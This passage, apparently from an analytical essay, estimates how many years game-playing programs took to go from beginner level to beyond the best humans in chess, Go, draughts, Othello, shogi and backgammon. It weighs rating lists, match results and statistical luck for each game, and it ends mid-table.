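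That figure has a wide margin of error. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, which gives its average score a standard error of about 0.14. A 95% range for its true expected score runs from roughly 0.31 to 0.86, so Deep Blue could have been anywhere from 140 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger. This range is too narrow, because the normal approximation used to calculate it works poorly with six games.

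Two equally strong players would often produce the same result. If each game has a 50% chance of a draw and a 25% chance of a win for either side, a given player would win a six-game match about 39% of the time. With draws as common as they were in 1997, a 58-point lead would take about 65 games to distinguish clearly from zero.

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, so he led 6½–5½ over the 1996 and 1997 matches, though IBM had upgraded the machine in between. Moravec's chart puts the 1997 machine at "over 2700", and Kasparov had reached 2800 in 1990, so the chart does not settle which was stronger either. The 1997 match does show that a machine could by then compete with the world champion at normal tournament speed, which makes 1997 a reasonable earliest date for the exit.

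### How far can we trust a rating list of programs?

AI Impacts instead chose 2006 as the end date for chess, using the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). Its members play programs against each other on their own computers at tournament speed. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, above Kasparov's highest rating of 2851, which he reached in 1999. Kasparov retired in 2005, so the comparison is not based on games between the two.

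Luck in the games is a minor problem here. Karlsson (2007) reported in *SSDF Rating List 2007-04-21* that Rybka's rating had fallen by nine points since the previous list. By July 2020, SSDF (2020) rated it 2908, give or take about 25 points, after 933 games. Its lead over Kasparov's peak is about twice that margin, but its lead over Carlsen's 2882, the highest human rating on record, is about equal to the margin. AI Impacts counts Rybka as having passed both men, but Rybka's rating of 2902 is only 20 points above Carlsen's. In a guide to its list written around 1995, SSDF warned readers not to attach any significance to differences of 10 to 20 points.

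The list's link to human ratings is a much bigger problem. Only differences between Elo ratings mean anything, so SSDF had to set the overall level using several hundred games between computers and Swedish tournament players. It acknowledged that such games became harder to arrange as programs improved, which means the link was weakest when programs were overtaking human players. It also noted that American ratings ran about 150 points above Swedish ones. Mac Hack's rating was American and Rybka's was Swedish, so the two ends of the chess crossing are on different scales.

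SSDF adjusted the level of its ratings seven times between 1985 and 2000, always downward, by about 280 points in total, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page. The last and largest adjustment lowered every program by 100 points because the top ratings were too high compared with people's. Given this history, the list might have needed another correction by 2006.

Lowering every rating by the same amount also cannot fix a list whose rating differences are too large. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer chess forum, Tomic (2000) argued that the SSDF list rated the strongest programs too high and the weakest too low. Programs of the time shared the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, and the same weaknesses, such as long-term strategy. A program that searched slightly deeper could therefore beat a similar program regularly, but the same improvement would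 help less against people, who differ in more ways. He suggested replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between programs.

Tomic offered an analogy with random walks but no data, so his numbers are only a suggestion. A correction of that size would still matter. If the list was accurate at 2600 and the right factor was 300, Rybka's 302-point lead over that level would shrink to about 227 points, giving it a rating of about 2827, below Kasparov's peak.

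A rating list based on modest computers can, by contrast, date the exit too late. SSDF tested Rybka on a 1.2 GHz processor, although much faster computers existed by 2006. In the 1990s it had estimated that doubling the clock speed adds about 70 points. In 2003 Shredder 7.04 became the first program above 2800, reaching 2810 on the same kind of processor, according to a ChessBase news item. By SSDF's estimate, a computer twice as fast would have raised Shredder to about 2880.

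Matches from those years help to choose between these corrections. Three matches between top players and commercial programs in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. Programs on ordinary desktop computers then won decisively in 2005 and 2006, the second time against the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Together with the list, these results suggest that desktop programs matched the best players around 2003 and were ahead by 2006. The crossing therefore seems to have ended no later than AI Impacts' exit date, even though the rating behind that date is doubtful.

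The chess crossing time depends on which of these dates we use:

| Entry date | Exit in 1997 (Deep Blue's match) | Exit in 2006 (Rybka's rating) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 (Moravec's estimate) | 40 years | 49 years |
| 1967 (Mac Hack's first tournament) | 30 years | 39 years |

AI Impacts' 49 years is the longest of the four estimates for chess. The shortest is still three decades, so chess took a long time whichever estimate is used.

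### Where did the time go within the range?

Chess programs played in enough human tournaments from 1967 onwards that we can also date several points between beginner and champion. The middle rows of this table use ratings from the American chess federation, which calls players experts from 2000 points and masters from 2200.

| Level | Year | Evidence | Years since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
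| Beginner (800) | 1957 | Moravec's estimate | – |
| Average tournament player (about 1500) | 1968 | Mac Hack, rated 1529 | 11 |
| Expert | 1978 | Chess 4.6, rated 2040 | 10 |
| Master | 1981 | Cray Blitz, rated 2258 | 3 |
| Grandmaster strength (about 2500) | 1988 | Deep Thought, rated 2551 | 7 |
| Champion beaten in a match | 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 9 |
| Above the highest human rating | 2006 | Rybka on the Swedish list | 9 |

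Historians disagree about when a chess computer first reached master level. Some credit Belle, a Bell Labs machine that reached a rating of 2250 in 1983. Levy's easy win over Cray Blitz in 1984 is also a reason to think 1981 is too early.

The grandmaster date has better support. In *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1989), Berliner, who led the HiTech project, described Deep Thought's rise in 1988. He reported that it tied for second in a field of more than 20 masters and later beat Igor Ivanov, who was generally considered as strong as an average grandmaster, despite hardware and software bugs. Deep Thought then shared first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles in a Californian tournament. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the $10,000 prize required a performance of 2500 on the American scale over 25 consecutive games against people, though Time magazine described it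 as an award for the first computer to achieve a grandmaster rating.

On the Swedish scale, 2500 American points would be only about 2350, so "grandmaster strength" in 1988 may be generous. In 1989 Deep Thought scored only one point at the Harvard Cup, an annual contest between strong American players and computers, and Kasparov beat it in both games of a match. The humans outscored the computers in all six Harvard Cups up to 1995. The computers' share of the points still rose from 16% in 1989 to a high of 39% in 1994, before falling to 35% in 1995.

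Programs took about half of the 49 years to get from beginner to master and the other half to get from master to beyond the best human. They gained about 1,400 rating points in the first half and only about 700 in the second. The second-half gain was smaller partly because the rating scale changed, since Deep Thought's 2551 would be about 2400 in Swedish points. Hardware also played a part, because Deep Thought used purpose-built chips while Rybka ran on an ordinary PC. Even after adjusting for the change of scale, ratings rose by an average of about 28 points a year over the last 18 years, compared with more than 60 a year from 1957 to 1968.

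Progress also came in bursts that the average doesn't show. Monty Newborn, who helped organise the first computer chess championship in 1970, recalled that iterative deepening, in which a program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, took programs from the lower part of the class just below expert to almost master level in a year or two. Tournament ratings show about the same speed but lower start and end points. Chess 4.5 was rated 1722 in July 1976, and its successor, Chess 4.6, was rated 2040 in April 1978, a gain of 318 points in 21 months.

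The gap between average and best matters most for the argument about the width of the human range. AI took 11 years to go from beginner to average tournament player and another 29 to 38 to surpass the best player. The average tournament player is much better than the average person who knows the rules, so going from ordinary player to champion took even longer.

### How well can we date the Go crossing?

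In Go, unlike in chess, the end of the crossing is easier to date than the start. Grace begins with the first Go program, which Albert Zobrist wrote in 1968 for his thesis on pattern recognition, but she does not know how well it played.

Her only evidence for beginner strength is her 2013 graph, based partly on Fotland's estimates. It shows programs above beginner level by 1987. She wrote that she had not investigated thoroughly and that more evidence seemed to exist. The entry date could therefore fall anywhere from 1968 to 1987, and even the 1987 limit depends on guesses that Fotland distrusted.

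Grace dated the exit using two results from 2017. In May, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. In October, DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasoned that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half against him.

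The 11% figure follows from the Elo formula, under which winning 89 of 100 games implies a lead of about 363 points. A program that wins 11% of its games against Ke Jie would therefore need to gain about 363 points to equal him.

Chance in the 100 games makes little difference. The 95% range for the October version's true winning rate against the May version is about 81% to 94%, so the May version would need to win between 6% and 19% of its games against Ke Jie.

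The May version almost certainly met that threshold, since it won all three games. A program with a 19% chance in each game would do that only about once in 150 matches, and one with an 11% chance about once in 750. We can't conclude from three wins that the May version was better than Ke Jie, because a player who wins 37% of the time has a 5% chance of winning three in a row. But even if we assume that pessimistic 37% and the lowest plausible lead for the October version over the May version, the October version would beat Ke Jie about 72% of the time.

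The remaining assumption is that a lead over another program carries over to people. Tomic's objection to chess lists applies here with more force, because the two programs came from the same developer and shared much of their design. The October version's 363-point lead over the May version might be worth much less against Ke Jie. But even if the May version won only 37% of its games against him, it would trail him by about 94 points, so the October version would need to keep only about a quarter of its lead to draw level. Grace's inference holds unless most of the gap between the two versions would disappear against human players.

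So 2017 is a safe latest date for the exit. The exit may have come earlier, because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. But Lee was no longer the world's top-ranked player, and a slightly weaker player could win a single match 4–1 by luck, so 2016 is better used as the earliest date than as the exit date. The end of the Go crossing is uncertain by about a year, compared with 19 years for the start.

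### A protocol for dating

These cases suggest a simple way to date a crossing.

1. Choose both thresholds before looking up any dates. State which people define each level, on which rating scale or test, and under what conditions, such as time limits and hardware. State also whether "best human" means the best at the time or the best ever. The terms of Deep Thought's prize are a good model, since they required a stated performance over a stated number of games.
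2. For each threshold, find the earliest date at which a program could plausibly have reached it and the latest date by which good evidence shows that one had.
3. Calculate the shortest and longest crossing times consistent with those dates:

$$\text{shortest} = \text{earliest exit} - \text{latest entry}$$

$$\text{longest} = \text{latest exit} - \text{earliest entry}$$

4. Report the interval and the kind of evidence behind each date. If nobody can put a limit on one end, report a censored duration instead of guessing the missing date.

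Suppose the lower threshold is a beginner and the upper threshold is an even chance against the best living player in normal tournament conditions. The protocol then gives these results:

| Game | Entry | Exit | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1956–1967 | 1997–2006 | 30–50 years |
| Go | 1968–1987 | 2016–2017 | 29–49 years |

The evidence does not show whether AI took longer to cross the human range in chess or in Go. AI Impacts gives 49 years for chess and more than 30 for Go, but the intervals for the two games overlap almost completely.

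## How long did draughts, Othello and shogi take?

In chess and Go, the strongest players finished their matches against the machines. In draughts, the deciding match stopped after six games because the champion fell ill. In Othello, no reigning world champion played a full match against a program until sixteen years after one champion had said that programs were as good as the best people. In shogi, the professional players' association restricted games against computers while programs were catching up. Each of these circumstances can change the exit date, and therefore the crossing time.

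### Samuel's program and the myth of a solved game

English draughts (checkers) had a working program before chess did. The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey finished one in February 1951 and first ran it that July, according to the Wikipedia article that AI Impacts used. Nobody seems to have recorded how well it played.

Arthur Samuel of IBM left better evidence in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), which explains how his program chose a move. The program looked at least three moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and assumed that the opponent would choose the reply worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features such as having more pieces than the opponent. One version stored positions with their scores and reused them in later games. In another, one copy of the program adjusted its weights while playing against a second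 copy whose weights stayed fixed. When the first copy won, the second took over its weights.

Samuel rated the version that stored positions as a "rather better-than-average novice" and definitely not an expert. After 28 games, people considered the version that adjusted its weights better than average. Samuel had little reason to underrate his own program, so his modest rating is good evidence that AI had reached beginner level by 1959. It may have done so earlier, because he wrote his first draughts program in 1952 and showed a learning version on television in February 1956. AI therefore entered the human range between 1951 and 1959.

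The program became famous for a game it won in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the account from *One Jump Ahead*, in which Schaeffer disputes both descriptions. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and he had not played in the leading tournaments. Other players generally considered him a major, the grade between minor and master.

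Schaeffer checked the moves with Chinook, his own team's program. The game was level until Nealey's 16th move, which gave up his last defender on the back row and let Samuel's program get a king. At move 25 the program made a blunder that should have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. Nealey won one game and drew the other five in a return match played by post.

The program did worse against the best players. Schaeffer wrote that it lost all eight games it played in 1966 against Walter Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger Derek Oldbury. Samuel gave a slightly different account in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), writing that Hellman won four games by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game over the board. He also reported that the program still could not outplay masters. Both accounts put it somewhere among the better amateurs in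 the mid-1960s.

The public drew a different conclusion from the Nealey game. Magazines in the 1970s told readers that computers were unbeatable at draughts, and most researchers moved on to chess. Schaeffer recalled that in 1992 he asked a member of Canada's research funding agency why it had rejected his proposal to study draughts, and the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

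The time draughts took includes about 22 years, between Samuel's 1967 paper and the start of the Chinook project in 1989, when hardly anyone was trying to build a champion-level program. The only serious attempt in that period came from Duke University in the 1970s.

### Chinook against Marion Tinsley

Chinook moved through the upper part of the range quickly. It was beating masters in exhibition games soon after the project began, and in 1990 it finished second in the United States championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge for the world title.

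The draughts champion was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor. According to Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996), Tinsley lost only seven of the thousands of games he played in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook. In a 1990 game, Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley told him, "You're going to regret that". Chinook was searching twenty moves deep and rated its position as better. Tinsley won, and Schaeffer later worked out that the program would have needed to look sixty moves ahead to see that the move lost.

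The draughts federations refused to let a computer play for the human title, so Tinsley resigned it and signed a contract to play Chinook. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship. In London in August 1992, Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. One of his wins came when Chinook forfeited in a level position.

Schaeffer's team improved every part of the program for the rematch. Chinook relied on three things:

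- It searched deeply, using the alpha-beta method, which skips lines of play that one side would never allow.
- It had endgame databases, which list whether each position with few pieces left is a win, a loss or a draw. These had grown from about 40 billion positions in 1992 to 148 billion.
- It had a book of prepared opening moves, twelve times larger than before. Opening mistakes had caused three of its four losses in 1992.

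It still evaluated other positions with a formula that the programmers had tuned by hand. They had tried to tune it automatically, but the results were worse.

The rematch began in Boston on 15 August 1994, and the first six games were draws. Tinsley then told the organisers that he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor, and on 18 August he resigned the match and the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995.

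### Is 1994 an exit date?

Under the rules of the match, Chinook became champion in August 1994. That result depended on Tinsley's health, and the six draws are weak evidence of the program's strength. In 1992 the two had drawn 33 of 39 games, or about 85%. If neither had improved, they would have drawn six games in a row about 37% of the time.

The longer record slightly favours Tinsley. He and Chinook played 67 games in tournaments and matches from 1990 to 1994, of which Tinsley won five, Chinook won two and 60 were draws. The overall score was 35–32 to Tinsley, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 16 points. But Chinook was improving, and the last ten games, four of them in the 1994 United States championship, were all draws. Chinook may have caught up with Tinsley by August 1994, but the results don't show that it was better, and its developers also regarded that question as unresolved.

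In April 1994, Chinook beat the official human world champion, Oldbury, by three wins to none, with nine draws. Oldbury had taken over the title when Tinsley resigned it. If the upper threshold is whoever holds the title, AI left the human range that month. But nobody seriously thought Oldbury was as good as Tinsley, so this date depends on a technicality.

After Tinsley died, Chinook was being compared with a weaker top human. On the American federation's list from about early 1996, Chinook had 2712 points and the next three players had between 2625 and 2632. The 80-point lead over the top human implies that Chinook would score about 61% against him.

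That rating may overstate the program's strength. The developers considered Don Lafferty the second-strongest player after Tinsley. Chinook drew all 18 games of a match with him in July 1994. In August it won one game, lost one and drew 18, and in January 1995 it won one and drew 31. It scored 35½ points in those 70 games, but its 87-point rating lead over Lafferty implies about 43½. Strong players can hold a draw in most games, so a program that regularly beats weaker masters may still struggle to beat the best. The team also admitted that it cared more about not losing the 1995 match than about winning it, so the score may understate Chinook's strength.

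By 1996 the doubt about whether Chinook had surpassed the best human players had mostly gone. According to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, it finished "miles ahead" of the strongest human players in that year's United States championship, its last tournament. I would therefore date its exit from the human range to 1994–1996.

 The crossing then took between 35 years (1959 to 1994) and 45 years (1951 to 1996).

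In April 2007 the University of Alberta announced a proof that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw. A program that follows the proof can't lose from the standard starting position, so it would score at least half the points against anyone, including Tinsley at his peak. If the upper threshold is the best human ever, the exit from the human range therefore came no later than 2007, and the crossing took at most 56 years. The proof leaves a gap, though, because championship players draw lots for the first three moves, and it doesn't cover every opening they might get.

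### Othello: equal in 1981, tested in 1997

Othello took its modern form in Japan in 1974, though it closely resembles the nineteenth-century game Reversi. Two players fill an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs over. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Nobody seems to have recorded a reliable date for the first Othello program. One writer had described a typical program in print by 1979, and in June 1980 Northwestern University hosted a tournament for six programs and two people, the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, and the American champion, Jonathan Cerf. Rosenbloom's *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* reports that each champion lost a game to a program. AI had therefore passed beginner level by June 1980, and it can't have entered the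 human range before 1974.

Rosenbloom's own program, Iago, came fifth. It valued each square by its location. Inoue beat it 43–21, at one point making six moves in a row because Iago had no legal move. Rosenbloom concluded that mobility, a player's freedom to choose among moves, mattered more than he had thought. He rebuilt the program around mobility, and in January 1981 Iago won all eight of its games in a tournament of twenty programs in Santa Cruz.

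Iago's game there against The Moor, a program by Kevin O'Connell and David Levy, who had bet against chess computers, shows why mobility matters. After 30 moves The Moor led 32 discs to 2, but it had hardly any useful moves left, so Iago could force it to make bad ones. Iago won 51–13.

Cerf, who had become world champion by then, wrote in a review of the Santa Cruz tournament that its top programs were "now equal (if not superior) to the best human players". If he was right, Othello programs took at most seven years to cross the human range, leaving it in 1981.

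Cerf's opinion deserves some weight because he knew the game as well as anyone, had lost to a program himself, and, as a champion, had little to gain by conceding. But his opinion was about games between programs, and Iago had never beaten a champion. Rosenbloom explained that human tournaments did not admit programs, so Iago could not earn a human rating. He did compare Iago's choices with the moves in the 1980 world championship match between Cerf and Takuya Mimura, and found positions that the program misjudged.

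Othello programs kept improving without a proper test against top human players. Around 1990, Bill, a program by Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan, beat the highest-rated American player, Brian Rose, 56–8, but only in a single game. In 1991, Michael Buro began the experiments that led to his program Logistello. Buro (2002), in *LOGISTELLO*, dates its first tournament win to 1993, four years before it played a world champion.

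The match finally took place in Princeton on 4–7 August 1997, between Logistello and Takeshi Murakami, the 1996 world champion. Althoefer (1997), in *Othello man machine match*, reported that each side had two hours per game and that Logistello won the first three 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26. It won all six games. A few days earlier it had won both games of a match against Tetsuya Nakajima, who had just taken a major Japanese title.

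Logistello's 6–0 score against Murakami is much stronger evidence of superiority than Deep Blue's 3½–2½ against Kasparov three months before. If each game had been an even contest, Logistello would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six. A player needs a winning chance of about 61% per game to have a 5% chance of six straight wins. So Logistello was probably well ahead of Murakami, and it must have passed the top of the human range before the match.

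Buro noted in his *Frequently asked questions about the match* that Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and examined about 160,000 positions a second, against more than 200 million for Deep Blue. He also wrote that Othello favours computers because a player has about 10 legal moves in a typical position, compared with 35 in chess, and because a single move can change the colour of discs all over the board, which makes it hard for people to look ahead.

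Logistello played better than earlier programs because it learned from data how to judge positions. Buro's *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* describes how the program scored a position by adding up values for patterns of discs, such as those along an edge or in a corner. The values came from a statistical fit to millions of example positions. Logistello also used ProbCut, which predicts the result of a deep search from a quick, shallow one, so that the program can skip deep searches that probably won't affect its choice.

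These dates imply that Othello programs took between 1 year (1980 to 1981) and 23 years (1974 to 1997) to cross the human range. The lower end requires accepting Cerf's claim and assuming that programs reached beginner level only just before they beat a champion, which is unlikely. A fair guess seems to be 7 to 15 years, but no match or rating from those years supports a particular figure.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a computer proof that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The proof can't narrow the estimate of how long AI took to cross the human range, because Logistello had beaten the world champion 26 years earlier without losing a game.

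### Shogi: matches by permission

In shogi, often called Japanese chess, players can return captured pieces to the 9×9 board as their own. The number of possible moves therefore stays high until the end, and endgame databases like those that helped Chinook are of little use. Takenobu Takizawa of Waseda University led the group that wrote the first shogi program in 1974.

Early shogi programs were weak and rarely played people under tournament conditions, so the date they entered the human skill range is poorly known. By 1990, when programmers held the first annual computer championship, the best programs had probably reached the middle amateur grades. Schaeffer's 2001 survey put the best programs at master level. In 2005 the program Gekisashi reached the last sixteen of a national amateur tournament.

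That autumn another program came close to beating a professional in a public game, and the Japan Shogi Association told its members not to play computers in public without its permission. It allowed one major match in the next few years, in March 2007. Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryuo, one of the game's two most prestigious titles, beat Bonanza, the 2006 computer champion.

Bonanza still changed computer shogi. Its author, the chemist Kunihito Hoki, was not a strong player. He had the program adjust its weights until its search preferred the moves professionals had chosen in tens of thousands of recorded games, instead of writing rules for judging positions himself. He later published the source code, and other programmers adopted the method.

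Public matches resumed in 2010. They moved gradually up the ranks:

| Year | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional | Program won |
| 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga, retired champion and head of the association | Program won |
| 2013 | Five active professionals | Programs won 3, lost 1, drew 1 |
| 2014 | Five active professionals | Programs won 4, lost 1 |
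| 2015 | Five active professionals | Programs won 2, lost 3 |
| 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki, winner of a qualifying tournament | Ponanza won 2–0 |
| 2017 | Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin | Ponanza won 2–0 |

The 2015 result is weak evidence of a human recovery, because the professionals had been able to practise against the programs beforehand and exploited specific flaws in two of their three wins. One program could not handle a rare but legal choice not to promote a piece. The developer of another resigned after 21 moves when his program fell into a trap that amateurs had already found.

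Sato held the Meijin, shogi's oldest title, so his defeat by Ponanza is usually taken as the point when AI passed the top of the human range. The 2–0 score alone proves little, since an equal opponent would manage it a quarter of the time. But Ponanza had won all seven games it played in this series since 2013, which an equal player would do once in 128 attempts. Most of those opponents ranked below the champion, which makes the run less impressive.

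Programs had probably caught up earlier. In 2013 GPS Shogi, running on several hundred computers, beat Hiroyuki Miura, who was then in the top professional division. In October 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan ended its project to beat a top professional because it judged that programs had already caught up. It based this conclusion on estimated ratings, without a match against a reigning Meijin. Yoshiharu Habu, the most successful player of his generation, never played a public match against one of these programs.

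An exit between 2013 and 2017 and an entry between 1974 and about 1990 give a crossing time of 23 to 43 years.

### When a match sets the date

| Game | Entry | Exit | Crossing time | What carried the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951–1959 | 1994–1996 | 35–45 years | Deep search, endgame databases and a prepared opening book |
| Othello | 1974–1980 | 1981–1997 | 1–23 years | Judgement of positions learned from millions of examples, with selective search |
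| Shogi | 1974–about 1990 | 2013–2017 | 23–43 years | Judgement learned from professionals' games, then refined through the program's own play |

The exit date is often just the date of a match. Programs first beat a reigning champion in a full match in 1997 in Othello (Murakami) and in 2017 in shogi (Sato). They had probably been strong enough for some time by then, possibly as long as 16 years in Othello and four in shogi. The draughts date may instead be too early, because when Chinook took the title in 1994, it had shown only that it was about as good as Tinsley.

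A compilation that uses match dates tends to overstate crossing times in games where champions seldom play computers. The effect is most extreme in Othello, where the crossing took 17 to 23 years if dated by the 1997 match alone, but at most seven if dated by Cerf's judgement of 1981.

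## How long did backgammon, Scrabble and bridge take?

Luck makes it harder to date when AI crossed the human skill range. A club chess player almost never beats a grandmaster, but an intermediate backgammon player beats a world-class one fairly often, so a short backgammon match is poor evidence of who is better. Scrabble and bridge also involve luck, in the tiles drawn and the cards dealt, and in both games players can't see what their opponents hold.

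### Backgammon: a lucky win in 1979

Backgammon is a race in which two players each move 15 pieces around a board by rolling two dice. A player who lands on an opponent's lone piece sends it back to the start. Either player may offer to double the stake, and an opponent who refuses loses the game at the current stake. The winner scores the stake, or twice the stake for a gammon, a win in which the loser has taken no pieces off the board.

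Hans Berliner started a backgammon program called BKG at Carnegie Mellon University in 1974. He chose the game because he wanted a program to judge positions instead of searching through them. Two dice give 21 different rolls, and a player has about 20 ways to play each, so looking ahead one more turn multiplies the number of positions to examine by about 400. BKG scored the position after each legal move and played the move with the highest score.

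Early versions of BKG added up features of the position, such as exposed pieces, with a fixed weight for each. Fixed weights reflect only a feature's average importance, so Berliner next sorted positions into classes with separate formulas. When a position lay near the border between two classes, however, the program would make bad moves that kept it on the side with the better score. Berliner (1980) named this the blemish effect in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*. He removed it by letting the weights change smoothly with slowly varying quantities, such as the stage of the game. BKG's score on a set of textbook problems then rose from 45% to 66%, and its share of the points against the best commercial program from 56% to 78%.

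Its results against people improved too. Berliner (1980) admitted in *Computer Backgammon* that an older version lost both its matches in a university championship in spring 1978, to weak players. In May 1979 a newer version won two matches in a Californian tournament for intermediate players before losing to the eventual winner. AI had therefore passed beginner level by May 1979.

On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8 played Luigi Villa, who had won the world title a day earlier. The program ran on a computer in Pittsburgh, linked by satellite to a robot at the table. BKG 9.8 won 7–1, taking four of the five games. Berliner described this as the first time a program had beaten a world champion at any board or card game.

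Berliner was also the first to explain why the result proved little. In the third game BKG accepted a double that it should have refused, and Villa was on his way to winning until bad rolls forced him to leave pieces exposed. In the last game BKG gave up its defensive plan and raced for home. Over the next 12 turns it rolled 31 more steps than Villa. Berliner gave the standard deviation of one roll as 4.3 steps, so the difference between two sets of 12 rolls has a standard deviation of about 21, and an advantage of at least 31 comes up about once in 14 races. Even then BKG had only about a 20% chance of winning, but it rolled a double six and won.

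Berliner reviewed the games afterwards and found that BKG had missed the best play in eight of 73 unforced positions, while Villa had almost always played correctly. He rated the program an advanced intermediate player, and estimated that a good intermediate would win a seven-point match against a world-class player about one time in three. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, gave it a 35 to 40% chance beforehand. The 7–1 score was surprising, but a program clearly weaker than Villa would still have won the match more than a third of the time.

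### How many games does it take to see past the luck?

The answer depends on how far apart the players are in skill and how much single results vary. Suppose one player is better by an average of $\delta$ points a game, and the result of a single game has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $n$ games the average result has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The gap stands out from luck at the usual 95% level once it is about twice that error, which requires

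$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Backgammon players usually estimate $\sigma$ at about three points a game with doubling. Bill Robertie, another former world champion, later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game to world-class players. With $\delta = 0.35$, the formula gives about 280 games, while the match with Villa had five. Even 280 games would reveal the gap only about half the time, because the weaker player may get lucky. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about twice as many games.

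The number of backgammon games needed to tell two players apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between them. If a program trails the best humans by 0.03 points a game, the formula gives about 38,000 games. Nobody can play that many against a champion, so match scores can't show when a program draws level.

### TD-Gammon and the experts' verdict

Gerald Tesauro of IBM began working on backgammon programs in the late 1980s. His first, Neurogammon, was a neural network trained on games between experts, and it won the 1989 Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs. According to Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), it played at a strong intermediate level, no better than BKG ten years earlier.

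His next program, TD-Gammon, learned from its own games. The network estimates the expected outcome of each position. At step $t$ of a game it produces an estimate $Y_t$, and one move later it produces $Y_{t+1}$, which is usually a little better informed because the game is closer to its end. Training therefore moves the earlier estimates towards the later one:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

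Here $w$ stands for the network's weights and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at step $k$ fastest. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

The network started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides. With only the locations of the pieces as input, it reached about Neurogammon's level after 200,000 games. It became much stronger when Tesauro added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, and he began testing it against leading players. The last column below gives a 95% range, assuming a standard deviation of three points a game.

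| Version | Date | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Late 1991 | Robertie, Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1992 | Top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | −1.1 to +0.8 |
| 2.1 | By 1994 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | −1.0 to +0.9 |
| 3.1 | 1998 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | −0.7 to +0.5 |

Every range includes zero, so none of these sessions shows whether TD-Gammon was better or worse than its opponents. The samples were also narrow. *Backgammon Books*, an online catalogue, describes a 31-game match with Robertie in October 1991, which would account for most of version 1.0's 51 games.

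The evidence for TD-Gammon's strength is instead expert opinion of its moves. Robertie estimated that the best earlier commercial program was 0.66 points a game below world-class players, and that most of the others were well over one point below. He estimated the gap at 0.3 to 0.4 points for BKG, 0.2 to 0.25 for TD-Gammon 1.0, and a few hundredths for version 2.1. If he was right, the best backgammon program improved by little more than a tenth of a point in the 12 years after the match with Villa, then closed nearly all the remaining gap in about three years.

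Kit Woolsey, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games using *rollouts*, which play a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compare the average results of the candidate moves. He concluded that TD-Gammon's positional judgement was far better than his own and that he kept an edge only in small technical areas. An online overview that draws on his findings, *the neural net backgammon programs*, describes the leading programs of that generation, including JellyFish, similarly.

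Rollouts are partly circular as evidence, because the program that plays out the positions may share the errors of the program being tested. But human players also tested TD-Gammon's advice with their own money. For about 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by placing a single piece on an exposed but valuable point. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon analysis that favoured moving a back piece instead. A few leading players tried this and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 hardly anyone made the old move.

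The program lost its 1998 match with Davis by eight points. *TD Gammon*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the loss mainly to one game in which the program made a bad double and lost 32 points, so it must have been 24 points ahead over the other 99 games. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the match and estimated that the double lost only about 0.9 points in expectation, which means the dice account for most of the 32. They thought that, apart from this mistake, the program might have played at a superhuman level. Strong players now check their games against later programs such as eXtreme Gammon and count any decision that differs from the program's as a probable error.

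TD-Gammon thus had roughly an even chance against the best players by some point between 1994, when *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* appeared, and 1998. Programs reached beginner level between 1974 and 1979, probably early in that period, because beginner level in backgammon is easy to reach. Tesauro found that a simple weighted sum of the pieces' locations, similar to what his network learned first, was enough to beat typical human beginners.

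| Entry date | Exit in 1979 (BKG's match) | Exit in 1994 | Exit in 1998 |
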